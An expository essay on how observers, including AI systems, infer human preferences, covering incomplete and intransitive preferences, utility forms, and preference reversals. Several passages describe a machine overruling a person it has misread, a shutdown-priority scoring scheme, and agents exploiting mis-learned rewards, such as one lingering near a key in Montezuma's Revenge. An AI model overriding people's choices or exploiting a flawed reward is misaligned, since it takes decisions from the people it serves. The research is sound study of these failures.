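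Ben's three suppers have six possible strict orders. If he takes tuna over anchovies, three remain. If he then takes sardines over anchovies, two remain, and a choice between tuna and sardines settles the order. An observer who asked about tuna and sardines first, then sardines and anchovies, could have finished in two choices if Ben took tuna and then sardines, since transitivity would put tuna above anchovies. Choices between gambles also narrow the range of possible utilities. With tuna at 1 and anchovies at 0, Ben's utility for sardines is at least 0.5 if he takes them over an even chance of tuna or anchovies, and at most 0.7 if he gives them up for a 70% chance of tuna and a 30% chance of anchovies.

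This method handles mistakes badly. If one mistake makes three of Ben's choices form a cycle, the only functions left give all three suppers the same utility, and the observer loses everything she had learned about how he ranks them. Bayes' rule with a noisy choice model avoids this by making conflicting functions less probable without eliminating them.

More than one function can remain for two different reasons. Early on, many functions fit Ben's choices because the observer has seen so few. In Miriam's case, several would remain however long the observer watched, because Miriam has no ranking of the two jobs. Benavoli and colleagues insist on separating a learner's uncertainty about someone's preferences from gaps in the preferences themselves. An observer who confuses them may keep asking Miriam a question that has no answer, or decide that Ben has no view on sardines when she hasn't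 asked him.

In one simulation, a program learned incomplete preferences from choices. The simulated person had two utility functions and could keep more than one option from a menu. She kept both an option with utilities (9.1, 8.88) and one with (9.47, 3.05), because each was best on one function. She rejected an option with (7.25, 1.79) because the one with (9.47, 3.05) beat it on both. From 100 such choices, the program recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve the order within each. The program started with the correct number of functions, which nobody observing Miriam would know.

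### Forced choice between incomparable options

Most experiments don't let people keep both options, and neither does the usual procedure for training AI systems on human preferences, in which people read two answers and must pick the better one. Benavoli and colleagues asked what a learning algorithm would infer from such forced choices about someone whose preferences are incomplete.

They assume that when she has to choose, she takes a weighted average of her two utility functions, and that the weight varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately:

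P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (v(x) − v(y)) / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) )

Here v is the average of the two functions at her usual weight, d₁ and d₂ are the differences between x and y on each function, and τ measures how much the weight varies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The standard model of a person who makes random errors has the same form, but with the same amount of noise for every pair. Miriam's noise is largest when her two functions rank x and y in opposite orders.

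Suppose her weight on the medical function averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes the hospital's first offer over the orchestra only when the weight exceeds two thirds, which happens about one time in four. She takes £40,500 over £40,000 at the same hospital every time, because the weight doesn't affect that choice. A learner that assumes one utility function and constant noise will infer from her wavering that she is nearly indifferent between the jobs, and from her consistency about salary that £500 matters a great deal to her. It will predict that she takes the hospital's second offer over the orchestra at least 95% of the time, when she would actually take it about 31% of the time.

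Such errors matter if a machine uses the learned preferences to help her. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues study, the machine can act on its own, do nothing or let the person decide. They prove that if she is rational, letting her decide is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she makes random errors and the machine is certain of her utilities, it does better by deciding for her. Forced choices make a rational person appear to make random errors, so a machine that is certain of what it has learned will overrule her even though she has made no mistake.

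A learner that allows for incomparable options lets a person answer that she can't choose between them. It estimates several utility functions and ranks one option above another only if it scores higher on all of them. When the functions conflict, it leaves the options unranked. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for such a learner, letting a rational person decide is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better on every function. They also expect such a learner to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

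The result depends on how people make forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues say that some rules other than varying the weights have the same effect, but not every rule does. If Miriam always settled such questions with a weight of exactly 0.6, she would look perfectly consistent, and a single function would fit all her choices. No one could tell from the data that she had regarded some of them as arbitrary.

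### Priorities that have no price

Someone may rank every pair of options and still refuse to trade one good for another. Suppose Miriam is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. She cares first about safety and considers taste only when two suppers are equally safe. This is a lexical ranking, so called because it works like alphabetical order. We can represent it with a vector of two utilities, u₁ for safety and u₂ for taste:

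x ≻ y if u₁(x) > u₁(y), or if u₁(x) = u₁(y) and u₂(x) > u₂(y)

For a short list of suppers with known ingredients, an ordinary utility function works just as well, for example one that adds 100 to the utility of each safe supper. But once there is risk, no single expected utility function can represent Miriam's preferences. Continuity requires her to be indifferent between a dull safe supper and some gamble between a delicious safe supper and a dangerous one. She prefers the dull supper to every such gamble, however small the chance of danger, so her preferences violate continuity.

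An observer can never confirm from a finite number of choices that someone gives one value absolute priority over another. If Miriam refuses to take a one-in-a-million risk of harm to get a better supper, she may be giving safety absolute priority, or she may consider the harm a little over a million times as bad as the improvement in taste is good. The two descriptions imply different choices only when the risk is smaller. For most people the second is more plausible, because nearly everything carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might forbid driving to fetch a coffee, since any drive could kill someone. If Miriam gave safety absolute priority, her taste in food would have almost no influence on what she cooks.

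A learner can also go wrong if it is restricted to continuous utility functions. Aryal shows that for lexical preferences only one such function is admissible, apart from its scale. That function represents only the first priority, so the learner would infer that Miriam cares about safety but could not infer her tastes.

Lexical priority works better when the first consideration is clear-cut. Benavoli and colleagues apply it to a machine that should obey an instruction to shut down, whatever its other tasks. A fixed bonus for obedience fails if there are enough tasks, because their combined value exceeds it. An infinite bonus makes every obedient option equally good, so the machine can't choose between them. If each option is instead scored by a vector, with obedience first and task value second, obedience always takes priority and task value decides between equally obedient options.

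### Circles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported evidence that some people's preferences run in circles. Eight students chose between gambles. There were five gambles, making ten pairs, and each student faced each pair 20 times, with other choices in between so that they wouldn't simply remember their answers. People often answer differently when they see the same pair again, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it at least half the time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, he tested this condition:

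If P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½

Some students violated it, and he concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that the condition tests the wrong thing. They imagine an academic who lets her student propose two places to meet and always picks the nearer. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times in 30. Her totals form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

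If someone's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings in this way, they must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The academic passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 fails, at 1.1, although he satisfies Tversky's condition. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, 12 fell outside the model, but only four did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce by chance. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that only one of the violations in Tversky's data was statistically significant.

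But their test can miss real circles. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) disputed their approach, and critics have objected that it considers only the overall proportions. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on half the occasions, and the reverse on the other half, every proportion is ½ and she passes. The test can also fail someone whose ranking is consistent. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who always ranks x above y and y above z, but errs in 5% of her choices between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. Her score is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so she fails.

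Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore added response times. People take longer over close decisions and are more likely to make mistakes on them, so circles caused by mistakes should usually include a slow choice. In two existing datasets, participants violated Tversky's condition on 21% and 15% of the possible circles. In 54% and 90% of those violations, every choice in the circle was fast for that participant. A stricter test, which compares the full distributions of response times for the two answers, also found substantial numbers of real circles. Typically, participants accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, then reversed them all at once by choosing a much larger prize.

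This is the best evidence so far that some preferences are intransitive. It doesn't depend on any particular distribution of errors, but it assumes that a stronger preference always produces a faster choice, which may not hold if, for example, one gamble takes longer to read.

To describe such preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the difference u(x) − u(y) with a function v(x, y) for the strength of preference between two options. The observer can then no longer use transitivity to reduce the number of comparisons she needs. With 100 options, she must estimate 4,950 strengths, and she can't infer any of them from the others without further assumptions. If the preferences form a circle, even a perfect description leaves a helper with no best option to provide.

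### The dispute over a single utility function

The main argument for a single function is that anyone without one can be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred stamp, whatever trades came before.

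The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has extended this kind of argument to completeness. If Miriam holds the hospital's £40,500 offer, she may exchange it for the orchestra, since she prefers neither. She may then exchange the orchestra for the hospital at £40,000, which she considers worse than the offer she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that Miriam can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This seems right, but the rule makes her preferences harder to infer from her choices. She will refuse to exchange the orchestra for the £40,000 job, and an observer who doesn't know about the earlier offer may conclude that she prefers the orchestra.

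Even if these arguments succeeded, they would show that people ought to have complete and transitive preferences, while an observer wants to know whether people actually have them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. They also object that a single utility function explains too little, since almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function.

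Convenience is a stronger reason to keep the single function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations. But a compact function can still be hard to use. They cite a proof by the economist Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no one can compute in a reasonable time choices that satisfy the axioms. A person with such a function has to approximate, and her choices may then violate the axioms even though her utilities don't.

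Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are often willing to trade off their values against one another within a particular context, even if they are unwilling to do so in general. A single function may therefore be good enough to describe Ben's preferences when he shops. Using one to describe Miriam's preferences between careers is riskier. A machine that does this will have to rank the hospital against the orchestra, and may then steer her towards the higher-ranked job before she has formed a preference between them.

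## How preferences combine and depend on one another

An observer who knows how Ben ranks tuna, sardines and anchovies still can't tell where he would rank smoked mackerel. It could go in any of four places, and his ranking of the other three gives no reason to expect one over another. The problem is worse with quantities, because zero to ten tins each of tuna and anchovies make 121 possible bundles, and knowing how Ben ranks three or four of them leaves nearly all of the ranking undetermined.

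A ranking of single goods is unclear when a person can have two of them together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat. But if she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well, and if she already has a dog, that she would rather not add a cat.

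Observers therefore have to assume some structure. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assumptions that let a few observations settle many comparisons. Preferences are monotone if a person always prefers more of a good, other things being equal. They are homothetic if someone who is indifferent between two bundles stays indifferent when both are doubled, or scaled up by any other factor. If Ben is indifferent between one tin of tuna with four of anchovies and two tins of each, homothetic preferences make him indifferent between two of tuna with eight of anchovies and four of each. If his preferences are also monotone, he prefers four of tuna with five of anchovies to both of those larger bundles. Neither assumption holds if Ben wants exactly one tin of anchovies, for a pizza, however much tuna he has.

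### Three ways for goods to combine

Bergen and colleagues made stronger assumptions. They took three utility functions from economics textbooks. Each depends on A and B, the quantities of the two goods, and on a single unknown number, α, between 0 and 1.

| Form | Utility of the bundle (A, B) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | αA + (1 − α)B | Two brands of cherry soda |
| Complements | min(αA, (1 − α)B) | Bicycle wheels and frames |
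| Cobb–Douglas | A^α × B^(1 − α) | Days on the beach and days on a cruise |

With substitutes, an extra unit of one good always adds the same amount, however much of the other good the person has. With complements, only the scarcer good counts. A bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, which makes α one third, so two wheels and a frame have a utility of ⅔, and two more wheels add nothing. Cobb–Douglas is in between, because more of either good always helps, but by less and less unless the other good increases too. If α is ½ and a holiday has four beach days, a second cruise day adds 0.83 to its utility and a third adds 0.64.

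We can't interpret α without knowing the form of the utility function. If α is 0.6, a unit of A is worth one and a half units of B when the goods are substitutes, but when they are complements, the person wants two units of A for every three of B.

Adding up separate utilities, as the substitutes form does, requires what decision theorists call preference independence. Roughly, a person's preferences about one good must not depend on how much she has of another. Ben's meals violate it, since he wants tuna for supper only if he had anchovies for lunch. (Conditional preference networks are a notation for recording such dependence directly.)

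In one of Bergen and colleagues' scenarios, John is choosing between two holiday packages that cost the same. He chooses three days on the beach and four on a cruise, written (3, 4), over (4, 2). The next year he must choose between (5, 5) and (8, 2). We assume there is no noise in his choices, so he always takes the better package.

If the two kinds of day are substitutes, (3, 4) is worth 4 − α and (4, 2) is worth 2 + 2α, so his first choice shows only that α is below ⅔. The new package (5, 5) is worth 5 and (8, 2) is worth 2 + 6α, so he takes (5, 5) only if α is below ½. If α is between ½ and ⅔, he takes (8, 2).

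If beach days and cruise days are complements, his first choice shows that α is above ⅖, because both packages are worth 1.2 at ⅖ and (4, 2) is better below that. An α above ⅖ means he wants fewer than three beach days for every two cruise days. He is then certain to take (5, 5) over (8, 2). He would prefer (8, 2) only if α were below 2⁄7, meaning he wanted more than five beach days for every two cruise days.

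The Cobb–Douglas form gives limits on α of about 0.71 for the first choice and 0.66 for the second, so only a narrow range of α would lead John to choose (8, 2). Bergen and colleagues used a prior for α that is highest at ½ and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With this prior, and still without noise, an observer's probability that John will prefer (5, 5) changes as follows.

| Form | Before his first choice | After it |
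|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 50% | 68% |
| Cobb–Douglas | 73% | 93% |
| Complements | 80% | 100% |

Depending on the form, one choice of holiday therefore supports anything from a weak guess to a firm prediction about the next. But the choice is only weak evidence about which form is right, because the three forms make it similarly likely. Under the same prior, someone would choose (3, 4) over (4, 2) with probability 74% if the goods were substitutes, 79% if Cobb–Douglas applied and 65% if they were complements. A better test would be to offer John either six days on the beach with no cruise or one day of each. Cobb–Douglas and complements both give the six beach days a utility of zero, so he would choose one day of each. If the goods are substitutes, he would choose the six beach days unless α is below one sixth.

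### How people judge combinations

Bergen and colleagues tested whether people make such inferences about one another. They recruited 480 participants online and wrote 11 scenarios like John's, three for Cobb–Douglas and four for each of the other forms. Each scenario came in 16 versions with different quantities. Participants saw what someone had chosen and said which of two new bundles that person should take. The researchers had to tell participants that the bundles cost the same, because people in early tests had assumed bigger bundles were more expensive.

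The researchers also tried simple rules that don't calculate utilities. The "max" rule assumes that the person favours one of the goods and picks whichever bundle has more of it. The "ratio" rule treats the proportions in the first choice as ideal and picks the bundle whose proportions are closest. The table gives the range of correlations between participants' judgments and each set of predictions.

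| Scenarios | Cobb–Douglas | Substitutes | Complements | Max rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas (3) | 0.62–0.80 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.30–0.80 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.55–0.91 |
| Substitutes (4) | 0.69–0.87 | 0.83–0.95 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Complements (4) | 0.46–0.78 | 0.23–0.74 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.26–0.80 | 0.70–0.94 |

Participants clearly distinguished complements from substitutes. The complements form fitted best in three of the four scenarios written for it, and the substitutes form fitted best in all four of its scenarios. But there was no evidence that participants distinguished Cobb–Douglas from substitutes, since the substitutes form fitted better in two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios.

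The simple rules also did very well. In nine of the 11 scenarios, the better of the two rules correlated with people's judgments at least as closely as the best utility function. In defence of the utility functions, Bergen and colleagues point out that participants were more confident about some choices than others, which the rules don't capture because they only pick a winner. They suggest testing the rules against the utility functions by varying the sizes of the bundles. For example, the ratio rule would have John take (3, 4) over (9, 9) at the same price because 3 to 4 is the ratio he chose before, but probably few participants would agree.

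The researchers also decided in advance which form suited each scenario, whereas an observer of real people has to work this out. Their model does not explain how anyone learns that wheels and frames are complements.

### A search through 526 forms

Textbook forms are popular partly because they are simple, but people's preferences may not fit them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested this for social preferences, where the two "goods" are payoffs for oneself and for somebody else. They listed 17 features that a utility function might have, such as a term for envy or an exponent that makes large payoffs count more or less than proportionally. Switching the features on and off produced 526 distinct functions.

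Stanley and colleagues had 73 students play a game in groups of four to eight. One player chose between two options, each of which gave 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 points to another player, who had no say. Computers drew each game at random from the 625 possible combinations of payoffs. The students took turns choosing and predicting what others would choose, and each gave about 120 responses. The researchers then fitted every function to every student's data and scored the functions by how well they fitted, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

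The winner has seven parameters. Let s be the chooser's own payoff and o the other player's. The utility of option X, when the alternative is Y, is:

U(X) = V₁(s_X − s_Y)^γ₁ + V₂(o_X − o_Y)^γ₂ − a · max(o_X − s_X, 0)^γ₃ − b · max(s_X − o_X, 0)^γ₃

V₁ and V₂ are the weights on one's own payoff and the other player's. The parameter a measures dislike of being behind, which economists call envy, and b measures dislike of being ahead, which they call guilt. Because the utility of X depends on Y's payoffs, the function measures how strongly someone prefers one option to another rather than giving each option a fixed value. It can therefore describe cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

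None of the six standard functions in the field came near the top, and the best ranked 255th. A plain weighted sum of the two payoffs, which has the same shape as the substitutes form, ranked 273rd. Functions built on a minimum or maximum, like the complements form, generally fitted badly. Exponents improved the fit more than any other feature.

But no single form suited everyone. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two functions instead of one, 37 of the 73 students were better described by the second, which treats payoffs as gains or losses from a midpoint of 3. An observer who assumes that people differ only in their weights would misdescribe some of them. (A method that Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu proposed in 2026 makes this assumption in a flexible way. It keeps one form of choice model and uses a neural network to let the weights vary with people's characteristics.)

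A third of the students had a negative fitted weight on the other player's payoff. Those with positive weights on both payoffs weighted their own about nine times as heavily as the other player's. Guilt was stronger than envy in 68% of students, whereas earlier studies had mostly found the opposite.

These weights are less certain than the ranking of the functions. Suppose that all the exponents are 1. Anna gives a weight of 0.7 to her own payoff and none to the other player's, and has guilt of 0.3 and no envy. Clara gives 0.55 to her own payoff and 0.15 to the other player's, and has envy of 0.3 and no guilt. The difference in payoffs between options X and Y adds to the utility of X and subtracts from that of Y, so it counts twice when they compare the options, while guilt and envy count once. Both women therefore choose as if an option were worth 1.1s + 0.3o when it puts them ahead and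 1.4s when it puts them behind. They will make the same choice in every game, even though their weights describe Anna as selfish but prone to guilt and Clara as altruistic but envious.

Stanley and colleagues say that separate terms for envy and guilt remove this kind of ambiguity, but those terms aren't enough without exponents. In the winning function, only the exponents can distinguish Anna from Clara. When the researchers tested their method on simulated players, it recovered two of the three exponents poorly, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.37 between the true and estimated values. They checked the finding about guilt separately, but with functions that had no exponents, so this check is inconclusive. The results also call for caution because the students received course credit, and because they knew they might meet the same player again, which could have made kindness or spite a strategy.

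### Inferring one preference from another

How goods combine often depends on what a person wants them for. Wheels and frames are complements because it takes both to make a bicycle. An observer who knows Miriam's ends and how she thinks the world works may be able to infer her preferences about things she has never chosen.

This is de Font-Reaulx's answer to what he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they ever get to show. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He is also confident that one of Emmanuel Macron's cousins, whom he doesn't know, feels the same. He infers this from other things the cousin surely wants, such as staying healthy, since he has never watched the cousin near a scorpion.

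Statistics can also sometimes predict people's preferences about things they haven't encountered. Spotify, for example, uses other listeners' habits to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach would work for choices that depend heavily on personal circumstances, and it can't work for outcomes that nobody has faced.

He proposes that the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

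V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

In a simple version, the impact of o on x is the expected value of x or its absence if o happens, minus the same quantity if o does not happen:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Here ¬x means that x doesn't happen, and the probabilities are the person's own. To use invented numbers, suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, so the vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the sore arm makes vaccination itself worth −1, its total value is 5, and she gets vaccinated. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and the total to −1, so she doesn't get vaccinated.

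An observer can also work backwards from Miriam's choice to her preferences. Suppose he knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes a sore arm, but not how much she minds the flu. If she gets vaccinated, a six-percentage-point drop in her risk of flu must be worth more to her than avoiding a sore arm, so the flu must be at least 17 times as bad as the sore arm. He can then predict that she would choose a new nasal spray over nothing if she believes it will cut her risk from 10% to 2% and its side effects bother her no more than a sore arm.

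Complements follow from the same formula. Suppose a bicycle is worth 10 to Miriam, and wheels are useful to her only as part of one. A pair of wheels is then worth 9 to her if she is 90% sure of getting a frame, and nothing if she has no chance of getting one. An observer who understands what bicycles are for doesn't need to learn from her choices how the value of wheels depends on having a frame.

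De Font-Reaulx notes that the probabilities in the formula have to be about what causes what. Otherwise the formula would count Miriam's infection against the antibiotics she takes for it. The outcomes also must not overlap. If V(flu) already includes the week of work that Miriam would miss, adding the missed week as a separate outcome would count it twice.

### The need for beliefs

The vaccination example depended on knowing what Miriam believes. If she refuses the vaccine, she may not mind the flu much, or she may think the vaccine hardly works. If she thinks it cuts her risk by only half a percentage point, she will refuse it even if the flu is a hundred times as bad to her as a sore arm. The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether she will avoid a friend who has the flu.

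This difficulty is easy to miss in the scorpion example, because nearly everyone believes that scorpions sting. People's beliefs about diets, investments or careers vary much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing between two sweets, which may require only a taste for one of them, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what a person thinks it will lead to. The links that de Font-Reaulx describes matter most for the second kind of choice, where an observer usually has to infer beliefs as well as preferences.

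### Mistaking means for ends

An observer can also predict a person's choices correctly and still be a poor helper. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but should look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

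Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from human choices goes wrong when people look ahead. The method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. But someone might prefer a clip that ends with a robot at the door of a burning house to one that ends with it in the garden, though nobody has been rescued in either. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of where it ends, meaning the future reward they expect from there. They prove that if each clip is a single step, the method learns the value of each situation and treats it as the reward, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

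This can be harmful, even though it gives the machine credit for making progress. Marklund and colleagues show this with a simple example that has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step, it has a small probability of moving to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can go on to the goal, which has a large reward, and then it returns to the common state.

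Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 to the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever earns 5 per step, while one that always moves on earns about 1.03. An agent maximizing the learned reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly mixing value into reward has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

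The proof covers only this example, but the same thing has happened in practice. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung, apparently because the learned reward was high near the key.

If Alice were offered ice cream that she believed was as healthy as vegetables, her choice would show whether she likes vegetables for themselves. Miriam's choice after learning that she was immune would provide the same kind of test. Such cases may not arise in ordinary life, and if they don't, observing the same choice more times won't help.

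### Where the explanations stop

De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on how a chain of reasons ends. A man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, r(o) represents this end point, and the formula does not explain why r has the values it does.

This weakens his claim that human values are not irreducibly complex. His own list of things people value includes fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Some of these are surely means to other things. But Ben may want tigers to survive for their own sake, and then his health, suppers and bank balance would not reveal it. De Font-Reaulx considers it empirically implausible that pleasure and pain are the only basic rewards. He also cites a large body of neuroscience research finding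 that the brain computes expected values in a common currency. That is evidence that people work out the value of means from the value of ends, but it doesn't show that there are only a few ends.

Something can also be both a means and an end. Marklund and colleagues mention the view that evolution made people want food and play for their own sake, although it favored these only because they aid reproduction. Hume's man, who exercises for his health, may also have come to enjoy exercise. The formula allows for this because V(o) has separate terms for value as an end and value as a means, but an observer who knows only the total can't tell how much comes from each.

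De Font-Reaulx's method works best for catastrophes. An unprecedented disaster would damage nearly everything anyone wants, so an observer can predict that Ben would object to it without knowing which of his preferences are basic. The method is much less helpful for a new outcome that someone might value or dislike for itself. Suppose a company offers to bring back the mammoth. If Ben gives money to protect tigers, an observer might guess that he would approve, but this guess relies on a resemblance between tigers and mammoths, and on other people who care about both. Ben might equally think that extinct animals should stay extinct, and he may never have made a choice from which the observer could tell.

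## Which of a person's preferences count: unstable, mistaken and higher-order ones

An observer who has never seen Ben make a choice about mammoths could ask him whether he would rather bring back the mammoth or save the tiger, or how much money he would give towards each. People often give conflicting answers to these two questions, even though both seem to be ways of finding out the same thing.

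Even a clearly stated preference may not be one to act on. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who says without hesitation that he wants a cigarette, but he wants it only because he believes smoking hardly affects his health.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 male students choose between bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

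The students chose the likely win about half the time, but they usually put a higher price on the large prize. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the large prize higher in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. Two further experiments used buying prices and real bets. The table shows how often participants put the higher price on the bet they had turned down.

| Experiment | Participants | After choosing the likely win | After choosing the large prize |
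|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness can't explain the results of the first experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a person has one true favourite in each pair and sometimes reports the other bet by mistake. If p is the probability that the favourite is the bet more likely to win, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29 to match the results. But it can't exceed 0.25, so no rate of mistakes can fit them.

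In the third experiment, students made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Afterwards he tried to talk 11 of them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only when he showed them how he could use their answers to take their money repeatedly, and two refused to change anything.

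Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. One student said a bet seemed worth something different when he wasn't comparing it with another.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again outside student samples, among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the bet with the likelier win put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize.

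Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes experiments that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran in 1979, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws that would have made preference reversals irrelevant to economics, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. They therefore ran the sessions themselves, offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for what participants had already won, and let participants say they were indifferent. The reversals persisted and even seemed to become more common when money was at stake, although later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison.

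A reversal might mean that someone's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing produce different preferences. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of money to the choices. Suppose someone chooses the likely win but prices it at $3 and the large prize at $6. The experimenter then offers her $5 in place of either bet. If she takes the $5 over the large prize, she has contradicted her own price for it. Circular preferences explained only 10% of the reversals. In nearly two thirds, people had priced the large prize higher than they valued it when choosing.

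Slovic describes a similar conflict over road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A government that wanted to follow public preferences would therefore choose a different programme depending on which survey it used.

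### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than consulting a complete ranking of gambles, jobs or surgical treatments. Different questions bring different considerations to mind. Slovic applies this to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it may not apply to simpler preferences such as Ben's taste in fish.

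Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, as summarised by Sugden (2024) in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, is that people have stable and coherent preferences but don't always act on them. On this view, people are prone to bias in an unfamiliar task, but with enough practice and incentive they discover what they prefer and begin to choose accordingly.

Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic reports two studies that eliminated reversals by putting people in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience without a market reduces reversals less. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let participants watch the lotteries played before making any decisions. Reversals in the usual direction became less frequent but remained more common than reversals in the other direction. Sugden and his colleagues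 tested Plott's hypothesis and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted despite repeated experience with real incentives.

The market studies are also weaker evidence for discovery than they seem. People who lose money by giving inconsistent answers will learn to give consistent ones, whether or not they had a ranking to begin with. A better test would be to give similar people different kinds of practice and see whether they ended up with similar rankings. If the rankings depended on the practice, it would be hard to say that the practice had revealed them.

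The two views may be true of different things. *Preference Discovery* models people who learn their own tastes by consuming goods, and who may learn slowly if they forget what they tried or if the experience varies. This is a plausible account of how Ben finds out whether he likes sardines, but a much less plausible one of how he finds out what a mammoth is worth to him in pounds.

If Slovic is right, a person may have no ranking of the two bets that is independent of how we ask. If Plott is right, she has one, but it shows only under some conditions. Either way, "she prefers the first bet" is incomplete until we say under what conditions. "Leo prefers smoking" is incomplete for the same reason, and there are several ways to complete it.

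### Taking Leo's choices at face value

The simplest option is to report Leo's present dispositions, meaning what he would choose now from given options presented in a given way. On this reading, he prefers smoking. A shopkeeper deciding how many cigarettes to order needs to know only this, and Leo's false belief doesn't make the description false. But present dispositions can conflict, as the bets show, and they reflect his mistakes.

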